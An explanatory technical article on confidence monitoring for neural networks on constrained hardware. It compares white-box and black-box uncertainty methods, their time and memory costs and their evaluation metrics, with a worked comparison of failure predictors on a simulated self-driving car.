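# Confidence monitoring for neural networks on limited hardware: what white-box and black-box methods cost and what they detect

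## What a confidence monitor measures and what it costs

Confidence monitoring means estimating, while a neural network is in use, whether each of its outputs can be trusted. The monitored network, called the base model, maps an input such as a camera frame to an output such as a class label or a steering angle. It returns an output even for inputs it handles badly, and a wrong output usually looks just like a right one. A runtime monitor is a component that gives each output a confidence score, meant to rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct. It can also trigger a fallback when the score is low. Engineers want such monitors in cars, aircraft, medical devices and small sensors, where the computer running the base model often has little time or memory to spare.

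Monitors differ in how much access they need to the base model. A black-box monitor uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box monitor needs the weights, the activations (the intermediate values that the layers compute) or the gradients (derivatives traced back through the network), or requires the network to be altered or retrained. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) repeat the usual view from earlier work that many white-box monitors are more accurate than black-box ones, but their memory and computing overhead makes them impractical where resources are tight. They also point out that the studies they review, on both kinds of monitor, did not measure latency or resource use at run time. For those monitors, the claim about overhead therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how they work.

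### Why the top probability can stay high on a wrong answer

The cheapest confidence score comes free with any classifier. The last layer computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits z₁ … z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax confidence is the largest of the network's softmax outputs. It often doesn't match the probability that the answer is right, although it looks like that probability.

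Softmax can give wrong answers high confidence, partly because it exponentiates the logits. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits gives the higher one a probability of 95%, and a gap of 5 gives it over 99%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average top probability of 91% when a classifier of handwritten digits was fed random noise. Softmax also compares classes only with each other. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The bird's features fit "cat" badly, but if they fit "dog" even worse, most of the probability goes to "cat" because the network has no other class.

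Training adds its own push. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observe that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its probabilities, and larger networks have more room to do so. In one run on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% over the same stretch of training in which the probabilities on the test set got worse. The network gained accuracy and lost honest probabilities together. (Guo and colleagues are careful to say that they cannot claim causality for the link with network size.)

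There is also a proof. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. After some point the scaled input stays in a single region for good, where the logit of class k is

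zₖ = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

for some fixed vₖ and aₖ. Unless two classes have identical slopes there, the gap between the leading logit and the rest grows in proportion to α, so for almost every direction the top probability tends to 1. Rescaling the outputs does not expose these inputs, and neither does a rule that rejects low-confidence answers, since their confidence is high.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not apply directly to images. They propose a training scheme that forces low confidence on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an output class and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the data. Both methods require changing the network.

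Softmax confidence can be inaccurate as a probability and still rank errors below most correct answers. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average confidence of 80% on wrong answers, yet a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. The ranking failed in some cases, such as a program trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech. There, the same score separated newspaper words from weblog words only 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

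### From score to fallback

A monitor compares its score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side. The alarm starts a fallback. In examples from Guo and colleagues, a car relies more on its other sensors, or a diagnosis goes to a doctor. Sharifi and colleagues describe blocking the output and handing control to a less efficient but trusted component, or making an emergency stop. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) scores camera images for driver assistance without consulting the detector that processes them. The uses it lists for its score include milder responses, such as maintenance alerts and cross-checks against other sensors.

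Engineers choose the threshold using recorded data, trading missed failures against needless alarms. Gawlikowski and colleagues warn that a threshold derived from a test set can become impractical if the inputs shift after deployment. An alarm can also be needless when the output is wrong, because not every wrong output is dangerous. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. A monitor that flags this mistake might stop the car unnecessarily.

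### Levels of access

What a monitor can compute depends on how much access its builder has to the base model. Even if the builder can see only the top label, the monitor can alter the input slightly, submit it again and check whether the label stays the same. Each altered copy requires one more run of the base model.

If the base model also returns its output probabilities, a monitor can use softmax confidence and the entropy of the whole distribution, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is high when probability is spread over many classes.

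A monitor with access to the training data can compare each new input with what the base model has seen. For example, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct familiar inputs and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. Monitors that need the training data but none of the base model's internals are called data-box monitors. Sharifi and colleagues mention the term in a footnote but classify these methods as black-box. This is common practice but somewhat misleading, because a company that buys a sealed component from a supplier often gets neither the weights nor the data.

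A monitor with access to a network's internals can read activations, compute gradients, or build attention maps that show which parts of an image drove the output. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) write in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that monitors that inspect activations give deeper insight into the causes of errors but often require substantial computing resources.

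Being able to retrain a network is separate from being able to read its activations. A deep ensemble is several copies of a network trained from different random starts. It compares only the copies' outputs, so it can run without access to their internals, but training the copies takes the data, the architecture and computing time. For that reason it counts as white-box here, as it does for Sharifi and colleagues.

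Papers label monitoring methods inconsistently. Sharifi and colleagues classify softmax confidence as white-box, although it requires only the output probabilities. Schotschneider and colleagues classify Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units inside the network, as output monitoring. Depending on the paper, "white-box" can include both a score that needs almost no extra computation or memory and a method that stores five copies of the network. A general claim about the resources white-box monitoring needs is hard to assess without knowing which of these it refers to.

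### Data uncertainty, model uncertainty and disagreement

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, can arise when the input lacks the information needed to determine the correct output, or when the training labels are inconsistent. For example, a photograph may be too coarse to show whether a patch of ground is forest or settlement. Better training on the same kind of data does not remove this uncertainty. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from shortcomings of the network, such as too little training data for some kinds of input, an unsuitable architecture, or a training run that happened to settle on one solution among many. The bird shown to the cat-and-dog network is an example. In principle, more data or a better model reduces model uncertainty.

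Gawlikowski and colleagues write the two as factors of one formula. For an input x, training data D and network weights θ,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

The factor p(y | x, θ) is the prediction of a network with weights θ and captures the data uncertainty. The factor p(θ | D) describes which weights the training data support and captures the model uncertainty. A single softmax output uses only one value of θ, so it leaves out the model uncertainty. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, but a few samples of θ may approximate it well enough.

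Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, get their samples by training M networks, five by default, on the same data. The members differ only in their random initial weights and in the order in which they see the examples, which proved enough variety in practice. For classification the ensemble averages the members' probabilities:

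p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, each member predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the ensemble's mean and variance are

μ* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ
σ*² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

The variance is the average of the members' own variances, which is data uncertainty, plus the spread of their means, which is model uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, draw the samples from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network T times with fresh random choices, and uses the results ŷ₁ … ŷ_T. For a single-number output,

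mean = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ
variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²

where τ is a constant fixed by the training settings. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, with no retraining.

For classification, a common way to isolate the disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose four members each give 50% cat and 50% dog. The averaged prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 0 and all the doubt is data uncertainty. If instead two members are practically certain of cat and two of dog, the average is still 50/50 with 1 bit of entropy, but each member's own entropy is close to 0. The difference is then close to 1 bit, and nearly all the doubt is model uncertainty, which the output of a single member would not reveal.

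An input-only monitor such as an autoencoder gives an image the same score whichever base model it is paired with, so it cannot distinguish an image that this network gets wrong from an equally familiar one that it gets right. Ensemble members agree where the training data determine the answer, but they can differ elsewhere, even on ordinary inputs. Far from the training data, members with different random initializations may also give different confident answers, although the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not guarantee this.

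Ensemble members can also agree on an error. Gawlikowski and colleagues point out that if all members give high probability to the same wrong class, their spread is small and the error passes as a confident answer. A monitor that checks only the input might catch such an error if the image is unusual enough. The comparisons that Gawlikowski and colleagues review favour ensembles overall. In one large test on shifted data, a five-member ensemble held up better than the alternatives. But they also report that a single network, whose outputs were based on distance to learned class centres, detected out-of-distribution inputs (inputs of a kind absent from the training data) at least as well as a five-member ensemble.

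### Time and memory

Running a base model takes time, storage and working memory. One forward pass, a run of the network from input to output, takes time t. The weights take up storage W, and the activations need a peak working memory A during the pass. A is smaller than the total size of all activations because the program can overwrite a layer's values once later layers have used them. A microcontroller, a single-chip computer with memory in kilobytes, usually keeps the weights in permanent flash memory and the activations in RAM, so spare space in one can't make up for a shortage in the other.

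A monitor that needs N passes takes N × t if they run one after another, with working memory still near A. If the hardware can run them in parallel, the time drops towards t and the working memory rises towards N × A. Ensemble members have separate weights, so storage grows to N × W either way, though designs in which members share weights need less. Dropout passes all use the same weights, so storage stays at W. Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout monitoring takes no longer than ordinary dropout because the passes can run concurrently, which is true on a processor with idle capacity but doesn't help on a chip with one core.

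A monitor that uses gradients needs a backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first and computes how the output, or a loss derived from it, would change with the network's values. In a typical layer, the forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights. The backward pass does two multiplications of about the same size, one to carry the gradient to the layer below and one to compute the gradient for the weights. A full gradient therefore adds roughly 2t to the forward pass, though this is a rule of thumb based on counting arithmetic, and real hardware departs from it. Memory can be the bigger problem, because the weight gradients depend on every layer's activations, which the program has to keep until the backward pass has used them. A monitor that uses the gradient of only one late layer needs far less computation and memory.

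In a hypothetical example, the base model has 100 KB of weights and 30 KB of peak activations, and takes 50 ms per forward pass. The activations of all its layers total 120 KB, the base model is one of the five ensemble members, and gradients use the same numerical precision as weights.

| Monitor (invented example) | Time, in sequence | Time, in parallel | Stored weights | Working memory, in sequence | Working memory, in parallel |
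|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50 ms | – | 100 KB | 30 KB | – |
| Five ensemble members | 250 ms | 50 ms | 500 KB | 30 KB | 150 KB |
| Ten dropout passes | 500 ms | 50 ms | 100 KB | 30 KB | 300 KB |
| One full gradient | about 150 ms | – | 100 KB | about 150 to 250 KB | – |

Softmax confidence requires no computation beyond the base model's usual pass except a search for the largest of a few numbers. The gradient method needs working memory for the 120 KB of retained activations, up to 30 KB for the gradient as it propagates backward, and another 100 KB if the monitor stores every weight's gradient instead of a running total. Keeping the base model's ordinary output as well as the dropout average requires an eleventh pass and 550 ms.

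Suppose a device has 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of RAM. The ensemble would not fit in flash, and the gradient would not fit in RAM. The dropout passes would fit in both but take half a second, which is fast enough for a sensor that reports once a minute and too slow for steering. Each method is limited by a different resource, so a device that rules one out may still be able to run another.

A network's file size is a poor guide to the memory it uses while running. In *Vision-Based Embedded System for Noncontact Monitoring of Preterm Infant Behavior* (2025), EfficientNetB0 occupied 7.41 MB as a file and 160.92 MB while running, mostly in activations and temporary buffers. The number of arithmetic operations is also a poor guide to running time. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* notes that its network needs far fewer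 operations than an older one, but that its measured latency depends on how efficiently the hardware executes each kind of operation. Its speed of 440 frames a second comes from a GPU, a large parallel processor, and does not carry over to a small chip. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) therefore recommends profiling latency on the target device, with its real clock, compiler and power settings.

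### How to grade a monitor

The most common metric for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of failures that the monitor catches against the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. The area equals the probability that the monitor rates a random failure as more suspicious than a random correct output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers all thresholds at once, engineers can use it to compare two monitors before choosing a threshold, but it does not show how a monitor will perform at the one threshold the product uses.

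The false-alarm rate at that threshold, meaning the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm, matters because when failures are rare, even a low rate can make most alarms false. In another invented case, a base model produces 10,000 outputs and gets 100 wrong. The monitor catches 90 of the errors, but its 5% false-alarm rate adds 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real. At ten outputs a second, there would be a false alarm roughly every two seconds.

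Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 15%, and recall is the share of failures caught, here 90%. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds gives the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, the area under this curve depends on how rare failures are. A monitor that guesses at random gets an area about equal to the failure rate, so the area means little unless that rate is also reported. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured both areas for softmax confidence. On handwritten digits, where 1.7% of answers were wrong, AUROC was 97% and the precision-recall area for errors was 48%. On CIFAR-100, where 21% were wrong, AUROC was lower, at 87%, but the precision-recall area was higher, at 62%.

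Calibration asks whether the score works as a probability. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues measure departures from this by sorting n predictions into bins by confidence, and taking the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B, weighted by the bin's size |B|:

expected calibration error = Σ (|B| / n) · |accuracy(B) − average confidence(B)|

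Their simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, and it leaves the predicted labels as they were.

A well-calibrated monitor can still be poor at detecting failures. If a network is right 95% of the time and a monitor gives every output a score of 0.95, the calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Halving every score of a good monitor ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the outputs. A fallback that triggers below a threshold mostly needs a good ranking, while a system that weighs the base model's output against other sensors also needs accurate probabilities.

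Average latency can also mislead, because it doesn't show how often a monitor would miss its deadline. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a text safety filter running on an ordinary processor took 38.91 ms on average, with a 95th percentile of 54.80 ms. The average is well within a 50 ms limit, but more than one call in twenty would exceed it. A hard guarantee needs a bound on the worst case, and even the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible. According to *Vision-Based Embedded System for Noncontact Monitoring of Preterm Infant Behavior*, the maximum can matter more than the mean in clinical use.

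*Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* advises programmers to use buffers of bounded size and allocate memory in advance. A monitor's running time is also easier to bound if it always makes the same number of passes, rather than making extra passes on hard inputs. For reporting results, *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) sets out a sensible protocol: run the same application with monitoring switched off, compare time, energy and processor load against that baseline, and give medians and upper percentiles alongside the averages.

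## Four monitors on one simulated self-driving car

Deep ensembles are known for being accurate but slow. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested both claims by running four runtime monitors on one base model and timing them. The base model is DAVE-2, a network from the chip maker NVIDIA that takes an image from a car's front camera and returns a steering angle. It has five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges, and five fully connected layers. It learns to stay in its lane by imitating a human driver. The car drives laps of a closed track at 30 miles per hour in a simulator from the online school Udacity.

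Two of the monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, come from earlier studies that Stocco and Tonella co-wrote. The other two are Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. SelfOracle is a data-box monitor, and the other three count as white-box.

DAVE-2 outputs a single number, not probabilities, so it has no softmax confidence. It is also hard to tell when an output is wrong, because the best steering angle for an image depends on the car's speed, and a small error may do no harm. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SelfOracle, therefore defines failure as the car leaving the road or hitting something. The monitor should raise an alarm a few seconds before the failure.

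### From a camera image to a score

SelfOracle makes no use of DAVE-2 while the car is driving. It has its own network, an autoencoder trained on images from normal driving in sunny weather. The version in the comparison compresses each camera image x into just two numbers and then builds a full-size image x′ from them. The score is the average squared difference between the two images, over width W, height H and C colour channels:

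e = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

Two numbers are too few to store an image's details, so the reconstruction depends on patterns the autoencoder learned in training, and its error rises in snow or at night.

ThirdEye starts from DAVE-2's gradients. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, compute an attention map, which gives each pixel the derivative of the steering angle f with respect to that pixel:

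h(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x

A large value means that a small change in the pixel would change the steering noticeably. In the paper's example of normal driving, the large values cluster along the lane's edges. A few seconds before a failure, many of them lie in the background instead.

Gradients can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. ThirdEye therefore adds random noise to each of 20 copies of an image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps, a technique called SmoothGrad.

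The map still has to become a single number. Stocco and colleagues tried averaging its values, and they also tried running it through an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. The version in the later comparison uses the change from one frame to the next:

change = (1 / WHC) Σ (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

Large changes in the maps while the car is driving are meant to indicate an unreliable network. As printed, though, the formula adds signed differences, so a rise in one part of the map can cancel a fall in another. If the large values moved from the road to the trees but the map's total stayed the same, the score would stay near zero.

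For dropout and ensembles, the score is the variance of the predicted steering angles. Grewal and colleagues trained 138 copies of DAVE-2 and built ensembles of 2 to 120 members. For dropout, they inserted dropout layers between all the layers and retrained the network, so the method lost its usual advantage of needing no retraining. They discarded dropout rates above 40% because those networks could not complete a lap. Switching off 5% of the units gave the best results.

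A single odd frame rarely affects the driving. Grewal and colleagues therefore group the scores into short windows and keep the highest score in each.

### Setting the threshold without any failures

Nobody can collect a representative sample of crashes in advance, so all four monitors get their thresholds from normal driving. The method, which Stocco, Calzana and colleagues introduced with SelfOracle, fits a Gamma distribution to the normal scores. This is a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers, with density

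f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

where α controls the shape, β controls the scale and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The engineer then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and places the threshold so that this share of the curve lies above it.

In one example, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the average error in normal driving was 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and about 0.065 for a 1% rate.

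The choice of a Gamma curve has some theoretical support, because the sum of the squared pixel errors is close to a Gamma distribution if each error is roughly normal. The argument is loose, since neighbouring pixels are hardly independent, but the curve worked reasonably well. On sunny laps, thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% produced false alarms in 4.6% and 0.2% of windows.

The expected false-alarm rate of 5% applies only to normal driving. On laps with added rain, snow, fog or darkness, SelfOracle caught 77% of failures with the threshold set for that rate, but it also raised an alarm in 12% of the windows that did not lead to a failure. Only 28% of its alarms on those laps came before a failure.

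With one-second windows, a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving means one false alarm every 100 seconds on average, and a 0.1% rate means one about every 17 minutes.

### Three kinds of trouble

Grewal and colleagues used recorded laps from the two earlier studies, in which the car failed 265 times by their count. The recordings form three benchmarks:

- Extreme weather has 21 laps with a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, including combinations.
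- Moderate weather has 30 laps with rain, fog or snow at ten intensities each, without the strong changes in light.
- In the faulty-network benchmark, the weather is sunny but someone has deliberately spoiled the training of DAVE-2, for example with wrong labels or a poor learning rate.

For each failure, the researchers checked whether the monitor raised an alarm one, two or three seconds beforehand. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 40 metres in three seconds, which is enough to avoid the failure, according to earlier work in the same simulator.

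Their main measure is F3, which combines precision P and recall R:

F3 = 10 · P · R / (9P + R)

F3 gives recall much more weight than precision. The reasoning is that a missed failure can kill someone, while a false alarm is an annoyance. For example, if one window in five came before a failure, a monitor that raised an alarm in every window would have a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F3 of 71%.

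False alarms can make a car drive worse if it acts on them. *Centaur* (2025) reports that adding a fallback to another driving system lowered its overall driving score, whichever uncertainty measure triggered the fallback. Catching more failures lowered the score further because the fallback manoeuvres were so cautious. Grewal and colleagues worked from recordings, so their alarms had no effect on the car.

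The table gives F3 in per cent, averaged over the three warning times.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 50 members | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Ensemble, 5 members | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

On average, the ensembles clearly performed best. Their lead over SelfOracle and ThirdEye was statistically significant, but the difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not. Doubling the number of dropout passes from 64 to 128 raised F3 only from 73 to 74.

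The monitors differ more in precision than in recall. The five-member ensemble caught 94% of failures, and 78% of its alarms were real. Dropout caught almost as many, 92%, but only 37% of its alarms were real. ThirdEye caught 88% of failures, with 24% of its alarms real, and SelfOracle caught 79%, with 60% real. Much of this difference doesn't show up in F3, which gives recall more weight than precision. For a manufacturer worried about needless braking, the gap between dropout and the ensembles would be much wider than the table suggests.

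The monitors did worse when they had to warn earlier. The five-member ensemble's average F3 fell from 96 at one second to 80 at three, and SelfOracle's fell from 89 to 61. In extreme weather, the ensemble stayed at 87 at all of these warning times. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues had seen something similar with SelfOracle and warned against reading too much into it. Their tracks had a lot of bad weather all the way round, and an alarm that stays on during a whole snowstorm will come before every crash in it.

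### Why SelfOracle misses a faulty network

SelfOracle beats the five-member ensemble in extreme weather, by 92 to 87. Heavy snow or darkness changes the whole image, often well before the car is in trouble, and reconstruction error measures that change. The ensemble caught every failure in this benchmark and SelfOracle caught 95%, but only 42% of the ensemble's alarms were real, compared with 72% of SelfOracle's. Ten members did no better than five here, but fifty raised the figure to 100%.

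When the network itself is faulty, the car is still driving a familiar track in fine weather, so the camera images show few signs of the fault. Stocco and colleagues describe a damaged DAVE-2 that missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score crossed its threshold a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's crossed only afterwards, when the view no longer resembled normal driving.

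SelfOracle's results on faulty networks fit this account. It caught 82% of failures one second ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 41% three seconds ahead. Presumably a car about to leave the road has often drifted far enough in the last second for the view to look unusual.

The set-up suggests that the ensembles' disagreement reflected images from a badly driven car rather than the fault in the network. Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2, kept only those that could drive several laps without incident, and used them to score the existing recordings. They do not describe including the faulty networks in the ensembles. If every member was sound, the fault could affect their disagreement only through the recorded images. The ensembles may have done so well because sound networks output different steering angles when the car drifts towards the verge, even if an autoencoder reconstructs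 the image well.

On that reading, the ensemble worked much like a data-box monitor made of steering networks. It would have beaten SelfOracle because its members had learned to steer, not because it had access to the deployed network's weights. The result also would not show how well an ensemble performs when the fault is in the training data, since all its members would learn from the same wrong labels and might agree on the wrong angle.

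ThirdEye is a cleaner test of internal access, because in the 2022 study Stocco and colleagues took its gradients from the faulty networks themselves. Its F3 in the later comparison was much higher on faulty networks (84) than in either kind of bad weather. Part of this difference arises because faulty networks account for about two thirds of all failures by the 2022 count, and the same number of false alarms lowers precision less when there are more failures to catch. Metamorphic monitoring, which runs altered inputs through the base model, could also respond to such faults without internal access.

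### A small ensemble was faster than the autoencoder

Grewal and colleagues timed the monitors on 11,031 images from normal laps. They gave memory figures for only some configurations.

| Monitor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 5 members | 2.5 ms | – |
| Ensemble, 50 members | 17.7 ms | 1.37 GB |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms | 635 MB (best configuration) |
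| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms | – |
| ThirdEye | about 105 times as long as ensembles | 7.3 GB |

The black-box monitor took five times as long as the five-member ensemble, and its F3 was 15 points lower. Sharifi and colleagues cite both this study and ThirdEye to support the usual view that white-box monitors require a lot of computation. The timings support that view for ThirdEye but contradict it for the five-member ensemble.

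The ensemble was fast because DAVE-2 is small, at about 4.7 MB per copy. An autoencoder is a separate network, and its running time depends mainly on the size of the image it reconstructs and hardly at all on the base model. If the base model took a little over five times as long to run and nothing else changed, the five-member ensemble would be slower than SelfOracle. Many perception networks are far larger than DAVE-2, so the ensemble could easily be the slower of the two in another car.

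Dropout takes roughly 0.4 ms per pass and the ensembles take 0.35 to 0.5 ms per member, so the two methods take about the same time per pass. The ensemble needs less total time because five passes through different networks gave better results than 32 passes through one.

ThirdEye's figure is harder to use because Grewal and colleagues do not say which ensemble they compared the monitor with. ThirdEye took about 260 ms per image if it was the five-member ensemble, and nearly two seconds if it was the fifty-member one. Either would have been too slow for the simulator in the original SelfOracle experiments, which produced a new image roughly every 80 to 100 ms.

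A better implementation of SmoothGrad might help. The method needs 20 forward passes and 20 backward passes, but the backward passes only have to carry gradients to the pixels and can skip the weight gradients. By the multiplication count used earlier, that is about 40 times the work of one forward pass, or eight times that of a five-member ensemble. If the measured comparison was with the small ensemble, most of the gap was due to something other than arithmetic.

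In 2022, Stocco and colleagues had argued the opposite, that uncertainty estimates required a great deal of computation and might be unsuitable for real-time use. They gave this as one reason for using attention maps, but had not timed the alternatives.

### From a desktop processor to a small chip

All of these times come from a desktop processor with eight cores and 16 threads, and the ensemble members ran in parallel. If each of five members kept one core busy for the full 2.5 ms, the same work would take 12.5 ms on one equally fast core, almost exactly SelfOracle's time on the desktop. SelfOracle also had all 16 threads available and would slow down on one core by an unknown amount, so the ranking on a single-core chip is unknown.

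The memory figures are even less informative about small devices. Dropout used 635 MB to run a 4.7 MB network, so nearly all of that memory must have gone to the surrounding software and temporary data. SelfOracle's 27.6 GB is implausibly large for the autoencoder alone, since it would hold almost seven billion weights at four bytes each. A more likely cause is how the test program loaded and stored images, which an engineer could change.

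File size is more informative. Five copies of DAVE-2 need about 24 MB of storage, which is little for a car's computer. But a single copy is about 18 times as large as the 256 KB of flash in the earlier hypothetical device, so the base model would have to shrink before an ensemble was possible on such hardware.

The accuracy figures have two weaknesses. Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for each monitor and reported the one with the best F3 on the same failures used in the final comparison. The chosen thresholds had expected false-alarm rates of 0.1% for the ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. An engineer has to choose a threshold before the failures happen and will usually do somewhat worse. The ensembles scored well at every threshold, so they probably gained least from this, but they also benefited from a wider search over configurations. The published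 results show the best three of 30 ensembles and the best three of 63 dropout settings, while SelfOracle and ThirdEye each ran in one configuration carried over from earlier work.

It is also unclear how often the car would have raised a false alarm on an ordinary sunny drive. Grewal and colleagues write that they counted false alarms on normal laps, but they also attribute the low precision to measuring it in abnormal conditions. The false alarm rate in normal conditions is a different measure from the rate in abnormal conditions, and a driver would care about both.

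### The same recordings gave the opposite order in 2022

When Stocco and colleagues introduced ThirdEye, they compared it with SelfOracle on the same three benchmarks. ThirdEye had an average F3 of 85 and SelfOracle 57. Two years later, SelfOracle was ahead, 75 to 66.

The F3 of 33 that Stocco and colleagues reported in 2022 for SelfOracle in extreme weather looks wrong. They list its average precision as 23% and its average recall as 87%, which would give an F3 of about 68. Averaging over very uneven weather conditions could explain some of the difference, but the other monitors' figures follow the formula closely. With an F3 of 68, SelfOracle's overall average would be nearly 69, and ThirdEye would lead it by about 16 points.

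Grewal and colleagues give a different reason for the change. The earlier study had treated every 15 frames as one second, although the recordings came from different computers and had different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues used each recording's actual rate, which is surely the better choice. The expected false-alarm rate used to set SelfOracle's threshold also changed, from 5% to 1%, while ThirdEye's stayed at 5%. ThirdEye's score then fell on all three benchmarks, most sharply in moderate weather, from 80 to 47.

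If decisions of this kind can reverse the order of two monitors, a gap of ten or fifteen points on these recordings is weak evidence that one is better. The ensembles lead ThirdEye by more than that, and they also lead SelfOracle by more than that on faulty networks. Their average lead over SelfOracle is closer to that range, at 15 points with five members and 19 with fifty. All three studies also share two authors and use the same simulator, so they are not independent checks on one another.

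*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers part of this comparison, using uncertainty to predict from recorded data how well a driving network will perform. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation with actual driving scores from 0.69 to 0.80, so the ensemble ranked above dropout, as it did here. According to the paper, dropout remains more efficient for larger models, whereas Grewal and colleagues found that small ensembles needed fewer resources than dropout on a small model.

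Sharifi and colleagues reused 31 of the laps recorded for ThirdEye to test another kind of monitor. It forecasts the car's distance from the centre of the lane over the next three seconds, using its recent distances, the steering angles and the weather. The monitor does not need DAVE-2's weights or training images, but it needs continuous measurements of the car's position in the lane, which a simulator provides automatically.

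## Testing a closed model with altered inputs

A car maker may buy a traffic-sign reader from one supplier and a pedestrian detector from another. Each supplier keeps its network secret and may compute confidence in its own way, so a score of 0.8 can mean different things for each component. *Online Black-Box Confidence Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Woitschek and Schneider, 2022) proposes a score that the car maker can compute itself for any classifier, using only the top label.

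Without gradients or training images, the car maker cannot run ThirdEye or train SelfOracle's autoencoder. It can still submit altered images if the component accepts external images. A sealed camera unit that contains both the lens and the network may not accept them.

### Counting the labels that stay the same

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label. Small changes leave the label alone if an image lies deep inside a region, but they can push an image near a boundary into another region. Neighbourhood confidence estimates how close the boundary is:

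1. Run the classifier f on the image x and record the label y₀ = f(x).
2. Draw N random noise patterns n₁ … n_N, each the size of the image.
3. Add each pattern to the image at a chosen strength λ, which gives the neighbours xᵢ = x + λnᵢ.
4. Run the classifier on each neighbour and record its label yᵢ.
5. Compute the share of neighbours that kept the original label:

ξ = (1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ = y₀]

The bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. If five of seven neighbours of a speed-limit sign keep its label, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

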